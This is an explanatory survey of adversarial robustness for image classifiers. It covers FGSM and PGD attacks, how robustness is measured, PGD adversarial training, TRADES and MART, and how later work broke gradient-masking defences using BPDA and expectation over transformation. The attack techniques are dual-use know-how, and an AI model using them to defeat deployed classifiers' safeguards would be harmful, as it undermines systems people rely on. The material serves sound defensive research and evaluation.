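# Adversarial training for image classifiers: regularising weight statistics, and why robustness stops at the attacks trained for

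## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool by training them on images that an attack program has slightly altered to make the network mislabel them. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) count it among the most effective defences and try to strengthen it by penalising correlations between the network's weights. Whether such a change helps depends on how one measures robustness, and the standard measure can overestimate robustness but never underestimate it.

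### What a classifier computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is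 large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

Three sets of labelled photographs are common in this field. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, CIFAR-100 contains images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Many early papers also used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training.

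### Small changes in the wrong direction

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a neural network can be made to mislabel an image by a change that a person would hardly notice. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Finding the smallest change exactly was too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the label flipped. The search succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. In one figure, a network trained on ImageNet labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich".

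They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black to white is 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A network can therefore tolerate a large random disturbance but fail under a much smaller change in a particular direction.

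### Why a threat model comes first

A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only if it specifies what the attacker may do. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask researchers to state a threat model for every defence, covering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

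The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong label (a targeted attack). For capabilities, most work on images uses a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change allowed, measured in a chosen norm. If δ is the list of changes to the colour values, its p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Three cases matter here:

- The ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest single entry of δ. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every colour value at once, each by at most ε.
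- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, so it limits the total amount of change.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopted the customary budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for both CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These values are meant to ensure that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

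Neither the ℓ∞ budget nor the ℓ2 budget permits every change that the other does. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 budget allows one colour value to change by half its range if the others stay fixed, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. Good results under one budget therefore do not imply good results under the other.

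An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits the defence is claimed to withstand. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. A researcher who fools it with a small ℓ∞ change that exceeds the ℓ2 limit has learnt something useful about its practical worth, but has not refuted the claim.

Norm budgets only crudely approximate what real attackers do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules in the name of security should give at least one realistic situation in which those rules would apply. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use on the grounds that a network which fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. On this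 argument, robustness within a norm budget is necessary for broader robustness, but how much more is needed remains an open question.

### The linear case

The arithmetic of a linear classifier shows how a change too small to see can have a large effect. Suppose the classifier computes one score, s = w·x, by multiplying each colour value by a weight and adding up the products. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. When the attacker adds δ to the image, the score becomes w·x + w·δ, so the attack contributes exactly

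w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie between −ε and ε. Each term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The perturbation δ = ε·sign(w) therefore raises the score the most, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. Reversing every sign in δ lowers the score by the same amount.

With 3,072 inputs, weights that all have size 0.01, and ε = 8/255, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. The attacker can then shift the score by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96, without moving any colour value by more than 8 steps of 255. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 72%. The attacker can therefore flip the answer on any image where the classifier was less than 72% sure, provided the colour values have room to move within the legal range.

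Random noise of the same size in every coordinate has far less effect, because most of the contributions cancel. If each colour value independently moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the typical shift is ε times the Euclidean length of w, here about 0.017. The deliberate change has about 55 times that effect.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and noted that, for a given average weight, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same. They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is far larger than 8/255, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them.

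The same reasoning applies to other norms. A change of p-norm at most ε can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, which is why the absolute weights appeared above. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so the best attack points along w, and in the example a budget of 0.5 shifts the score by 0.28. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, so the best attack changes only the inputs with the largest absolute weights, and a budget of 10 shifts the score by only 0.1. A linear classifier resists ℓ∞ changes when the sum of its absolute weights is small relative to its scores, and ℓ1 changes when its largest absolute weight is small. A training method that reduces one of these quantities does not necessarily reduce the other.

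Researchers dispute how far this explains the behaviour of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, citing the success of an attack built on a linear approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Along a straight line through image space, a network with piecewise-linear activation functions is a series of linear pieces. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece, but they did not, and the networks changed slope more often along the attack direction than along random ones. This is strong evidence against the explanation as first stated. The arithmetic for linear classifiers still holds, however, and a function made of many short pieces can still rise steadily in one direction, so the accumulation of many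 small aligned changes may still be part of the explanation.

### Two attacks that follow the gradient

For a deep network there is no single weight vector to read off. An attacker who knows the network can instead compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as linear around the image and applies the optimal linear attack:

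x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss and y the correct label. The attack computes one gradient, keeps only the signs, and moves every colour value by the full budget. As *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) noted, this costs a single backward pass through the network. On a linear classifier it is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack. On a deep network the slope can change within the budget, and one long step may overshoot or head the wrong way.

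Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Despite the name it climbs, since the attacker wants the loss to rise. In its ℓ∞ form it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting image inside the budget, by shifting each colour value of x by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move each colour value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
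3. Project the result back into the budget: if a colour value now differs from its original by more than ε, set it to the nearest permitted value. Keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the final image.

For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total change exceeds the budget, the projection shrinks it to fit.

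The step size α and the number of steps have to suit the perturbation budget ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. Seven steps cover at most 14/255, slightly less than the permitted range's full width of 16/255. Twenty steps can cover 40/255, more than twice that width, which gives the attack time to correct a bad start.

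The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a climb from one point finds only one of them. To see how much the starting point affects the result, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The peaks were far apart but similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. That is a reasonable reading of the experiment, though they conceded that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods seldom find.

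### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD as described are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture and every weight. Carlini and colleagues recommend this assumption as the default because, as cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century, a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

In a query attack, the attacker cannot see inside the network and learns about it by sending images and reading the outputs. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes such attackers as limited by a query budget and by how much information each output gives. Score-based attacks use the output probabilities or logits, from which they can estimate the direction in which the loss increases. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label and need many more queries. They typically start by locating the boundary between two labels and then move along it. A query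 attacker has less information than a white-box attacker, so query attacks should succeed less often. When they succeed more often, Carlini and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the defence has disabled the gradient attack without removing the adversarial examples.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples against it with a white-box method, and submits them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one small digit classifier also fooled a second one of a different size 20.3% of the time, whereas stronger random noise never did. Images made to fool the second classifier fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) found that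 most published tests used pairs of networks with overlapping training data. The success rates in those tests are therefore probably higher than an attacker who knew nothing about the target would achieve.

### Why the measured figure is an upper limit

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard for norm budgets even on single-layer networks, so it is impractical for networks of useful size. Testing random changes instead can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

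Researchers run an attack and report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, because it has found a permitted change that fools the network, but a failed attack may have missed such a change. The reported share therefore includes every robust image and possibly some that are not robust, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that set of test images.

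The gap can be large. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on PGD images, with attacks of different kinds, all at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

| Attack | Network used to make the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy of the same kind | 64.2% |
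| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

A tester who used only the weakest transfer attack would have reported 86% robust accuracy and concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The network's true robust accuracy was at most 45.8%, and a stronger attack might have lowered that bound further.

Some reported robustness figures can be ruled out without running an experiment. Mądry and colleagues cite a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who tested with FGSM alone and reported 70% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with any budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%. FGSM must therefore have missed adversarial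 examples for most of the images.

Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change within the budget alters the label, give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left them out of their leaderboard because the bounds are often well below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not designed for certification. Most networks therefore have to be evaluated with attacks, and it is sensible to run several different ones and count an image as robustly classified only if all of them fail on it. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, works this way, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

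Although researchers agree on a tool, their evaluation practices still vary. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise unverified attack code, mismatched models and uneven computing budgets. If one paper reports a robust accuracy of 50% and another reports 55%, the difference may reflect a better defence or just a weaker attack. Readers can tell which only if both papers used the same attack with the same settings and computing budget.

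## Training on worst-case images: PGD adversarial training and TRADES

The attacks used to measure robustness can also be used to generate training images. Mądry and colleagues built a training method around PGD in 2017, and most later methods modify theirs. They first defined what a robust classifier should achieve and then derived the training method from that definition.

### The min-max objective

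Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x and their correct labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Objectives of this form have a long history in statistics, going back to papers that Abraham Wald published from 1939 onwards.

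If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted perturbation of that image can fool the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Defences designed against one attack do not provide this guarantee. But the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which PGD may not find.

The objective also has a flaw that better attacks would not fix. It uses a loss, usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), although the aim is to reduce errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that raising the cross-entropy does not guarantee more errors. Suppose that one perturbation of a cat photograph leads the network to give probabilities of 0.40 to cat, 0.30 to dog and 0.30 to frog, and another leads it to give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The loss is 0.92 for the first and 0.80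 for the second. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore chooses the first, which the network still classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies as a dog.

### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps until the loss stops improving:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD (7 steps for CIFAR-10) on each image against the network as it currently stands.
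3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original, correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the altered images as fixed, and move the weights a small step against it.
5. Discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

The attack has to run again each time because the weights keep changing, and an image that fooled the network earlier may no longer do so. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several random starts per batch, since every image gets a new start the next time it is used. They trained the network only on altered images, not the clean originals.

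### Why the gradient at the worst case is used

Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this does no harm. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously, and that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

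∇θ max L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

Roughly, δ* is already the attacker's best perturbation, so shifting it slightly changes the loss far less than the step in the weights does.

Neural networks violate these conditions. Many contain units that replace negative numbers with zero, which creates kinks in the loss where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and nobody seems to regard the kinks as the serious problem.

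A more serious problem is that PGD stops at a local peak instead of finding the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that this peak is the highest point of some smaller region, so the weight step still reduces the loss against an attacker confined to that region. This is weaker than the original claim, because the loss may rise elsewhere within the perturbation budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation is zero, so training cannot proceed.

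Even when the worst-case perturbation is found exactly, stepping against the gradient there can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that such a step lowers it at any worst-case perturbation, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The step can fail when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, both currently 0, and two perturbations of an image produce the losses 1 + 2a + b and 1 − a + b. Both losses equal 1. The gradient of the first is (2, 1), and a step of size t against it sets a to −2t and b to −t. The first loss falls to 1 − 5t, but the second rises to 1 + t, so the worst-case loss rises however small t is. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

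*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the right direction depends on all the tied perturbations together. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that approximates this direction from several of them. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values across a batch. They concede that they cannot explain this with current theory.

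In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat training as a game in which attacker and classifier take turns making their best reply to each other. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a single stable solution and that solution is robust. The proof does not directly cover real training, which takes one small weight step per attack instead of a full best reply, but adversarial training also failed to converge in their experiments.

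The case for the loop is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial training images fell consistently during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that the method works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

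### Larger networks and the first CIFAR-10 figures

A boundary that separates the training images by class may still pass close to many of them. The boundary may have to bend much more to keep every image's whole neighbourhood on the correct side, and Mądry and colleagues expected this to require a larger network. On MNIST, they started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks gave every digit the same label when trained on PGD images, although they could learn to classify clean digits accurately.

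On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with a version whose layers were ten times wider, all at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
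| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under PGD-20 from almost zero to over 40% on both networks. The extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under PGD-20, so on CIFAR-10 the larger network mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that came with robustness. Only two sizes were tested, too few to establish how far that pattern extends.

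The results on MNIST were much better, with 89.3% accuracy under the hardest PGD test at a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues found that this network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters worked as thresholds, removing small changes to dark pixels. Thresholding suits handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but would presumably help much less with photographs. It was also not enough by itself, because when they tried building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image.

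Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure networks were within reach and invited others to attack their models. They also called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

A network can fail on an attacked image because it would have got the clean image wrong anyway, or because the attack changed a correct answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this distinction the basis of a new loss. They write

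robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that some permitted change flips the answer. The wide PGD-trained network above had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 54.2%. Its boundary error was therefore at least 41.5%, more than three times its clean error.

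Lowering one of the two errors can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem in which the classifier with no clean error fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer fails on only half. They wanted a training method that lets the user choose how to weight the two errors.

Error counts jump from 0 to 1 and give no useful gradient, so each term needs a smooth substitute. Their method, TRADES, uses the ordinary loss on the clean image for the clean error. For the boundary error it uses the largest change in the network's output that an attacker can cause. In the usual form, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also sets out, the measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

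L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

Here p(x) and p(x′) are the lists of probabilities that the network gives for the clean and the altered image, and KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/p′ₖ), summed over the classes. The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ and note that the lists can also be swapped in the divergence.

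The loop resembles PGD training, but the attack differs in two ways. The attack increases the KL divergence and does not use the label, so the second term can also be computed for unlabelled images. It also starts from a very small random shift of the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself.

Zhang and colleagues proved, for two classes, that substitutes of this kind give an upper limit on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error, and that no general limit could be tighter. When they tested this on a small task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s, the limit exceeded the quantity it bounds by less than 0.007. The robust error itself was only about 0.006, so the limit was roughly double that quantity. They describe the version for ten or more classes, which people use in practice, as a heuristic extension of the two-class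 theory.

### One image through both losses

An example with invented probabilities shows how the two losses differ. Two networks classify a photograph of a cat. The confident network gives cat, dog and frog probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the clean image, and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 after an attacker alters it. The cautious network gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in both cases. For simplicity, the example assumes that both training methods find the same altered image.

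PGD training computes the loss only on the altered image. The confident network's loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20, and the cautious network's is −ln 0.40 = 0.92.

TRADES starts from the clean loss, which is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 for the confident network, and adds β times the divergence:

0.80 ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.785 − 0.208 − 0.035 = 0.542.

The cautious network's output does not change at all, so its divergence is zero and its loss is 0.92 whatever the weight.

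| Network | PGD training loss | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.20 | 0.77 | 3.48 |
| Cautious | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With β = 1, the TRADES loss is lower for the confident network, which is right about the clean image by a wide margin but wrong about the altered one. With β = 6, the loss is lower for the cautious network, which is barely right about both. The switch happens at a β of about 1.3. The PGD training loss is lower for the cautious network in this example, and it has no equivalent weight to adjust.

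### What the weight did in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and tested each version with PGD-20 at ε = 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 more. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, which they suggest is probably because the task is easier.

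In the main comparison, a wide network trained using TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under PGD-20. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% under the same attack. It had scored 45.8% in their own test, presumably because they used a different step size. TRADES therefore gained almost 10 points of robust accuracy and lost about 2 points of clean accuracy. With β = 1, it was slightly better on both measures, at 88.6% and 49.1%.

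Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy at β = 6 only to 56.4%. This is good evidence that PGD could not lower it much further, but a different kind of attack might. An entry based on TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. The attackers in that challenge saw only predicted labels, and fooling the winning entry took an average ℓ2 change 11.41% larger than fooling the runner-up.

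These scores now belong to the history of the field, since they predate AutoAttack.

### MART

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* introduced MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which gives more weight to images the network already gets wrong. The KL term in TRADES ignores the label, so when the network misclassifies a clean image, matching the altered image to it can reinforce a wrong answer. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) describes this problem and adds that altered versions of such images are the most likely to be misclassified. MART applies its label loss to the altered image, with an extra penalty on the most probable wrong class, and multiplies the KL term by one minus the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. In the cat example, that factor is 0.2 for the confident network and 0.6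 for the cautious one.

### What training costs

A forward pass computes the network's output and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. PGD training needs one of each for every attack step and another of each for the weight update, so the 7-step version needs eight of each and takes roughly eight times as long.

TRADES needs somewhat more computation than PGD adversarial training for the same number of steps, because its update uses both the clean and the altered images. Zhang and colleagues used 10 attack steps on CIFAR-10, which takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes for the attack, two of each for the update, and one more forward pass for the clean probabilities that the attack compares against. They say adversarial training generally slows training more than tenfold, and point to faster algorithms that avoid most of this slowdown by reusing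 computation.

### Single-step training and its sudden failure

Training on FGSM images reduces the computation to two forward and two backward passes per batch, because the attack takes only one step. But the resulting network can still be vulnerable to PGD. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, a wide network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images, more than the 90.3% it managed on clean images, but 0.0% of PGD images.

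Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognise. They call this label leaking, because the perturbation gives away the correct answer and so can make the image easier to classify.

FGSM training can lower its loss either by making the network robust throughout the budget or by bending the loss surface so that one full-length step ends where the loss is low. Suppose the loss along the attack direction peaks at a distance of 3/255 and has dropped again by 8/255. FGSM steps straight to 8/255 and finds a low loss, while PGD takes shorter steps and can stop near the peak. Training on FGSM images does not penalise that peak. The risk grows with the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD.

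Single-step training is far more usable when the step starts from a random point inside the budget. Accuracy under PGD may then rise for many epochs (passes through the training set), much as it does in PGD training, but it can collapse to almost zero within about one epoch while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, a slower decline on test images that also affects multi-step training. Because single-step accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, anyone who trains this way should run a short PGD attack on some held-out images after every epoch and keep the last weights from before a collapse.

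### The two losses in recent work

PGD training and TRADES still serve as starting points. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) write both as cases of a single update rule, which minimises the clean loss plus β times a second term. When that term is the adversarial loss minus the clean loss, β = 0 gives ordinary training, β = 1 gives PGD training and β = ½ gives an equal mixture. Replacing the difference with a KL divergence gives TRADES. Wang and colleagues consider adversarial training the most effective defence available, but they say two problems hold back its use. It lowers clean accuracy, and its robustness carries over poorly from one norm to another.

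New methods often add to these losses instead of replacing them. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, combined S2O, their penalty on weight correlations, with each of PGD training, TRADES and MART. The 2026 version of S2O by Jin and colleagues also starts from the min-max objective. The gain reported for such an addition is relative to a particular base loss. For TRADES, it also depends on the loss weight β, since changing β alone moved robust accuracy by 24 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

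## Retesting published defences with stronger attacks

A reported gain over PGD training or TRADES is credible only if it was measured with a strong attack. From 2018 onwards, researchers retested peer-reviewed defences with more careful attacks and found that much of the claimed robustness disappeared. Many defences lost nearly all of their accuracy under attack, whereas PGD adversarial training lost a few percentage points.

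### Defences that hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were presented as resistant to an attacker who knows every weight, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, making the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the threat model stated in each defence's paper.

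PGD uses the gradient to find changes to the image that increase the loss, and a defence can obscure that gradient in several ways. It can insert a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or it can pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Moving a value from 0.63 to 0.64 doesn't change the network's input, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, however. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is enough to move 0.63 to 0.661, which rounds to 0.7 instead of 0.6. The network's input then changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget.

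Athalye and colleagues' answer was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, including the rounding. On the way back, when computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a step g that returns roughly what it received, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. Its slope is 1, so

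∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations, but the errors matter little over many iterations. The forward pass still has to use the defence's real step. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack became far weaker or failed altogether, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different network.

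If a defence applies a random transformation to each image, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the transformations. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients, so at every step the attacker computes the gradient for several random draws and moves along their mean. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Averaging ten independent draws shrinks the random part of the gradient to about a third of its size for a single draw. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of one defence, which switches off units in the network at random, to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

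| Defence | What hides the gradient | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Colour values become strings of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches | A random step with no useful slope | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | A new random draw for each image | 32.8% | 0.0% |
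| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

The datasets and budgets differ from row to row, so the table shows how far each defence's claimed robustness fell but does not rank the defences. The paper that introduced random resizing described an attack over many random draws as computationally impossible.

Thermometer encoding reduced robustness when its inventors combined it with adversarial training. The combination kept 30% accuracy under attack, whereas PGD training without the encoding kept 47% at the same budget. Adversarial training is weaker when the attack that generates its training images is weak. The inventors used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the network was not trained on the strong adversarial examples that BPDA later found.

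Two of the nine defences did not mask gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for one of them. The other, cascade adversarial training, also held up, but its reported accuracy was only 16% against perturbations half the usual size.

### AutoAttack's four parts

In most papers after 2018, researchers tested their defences with PGD but chose the step size and number of steps themselves. Carlini and colleagues published evaluation guidelines in 2019, but researchers who tried to follow them still overestimated the robustness of their defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed this on the lack of a test that works without tuning. They combined four attacks into such a test, AutoAttack.

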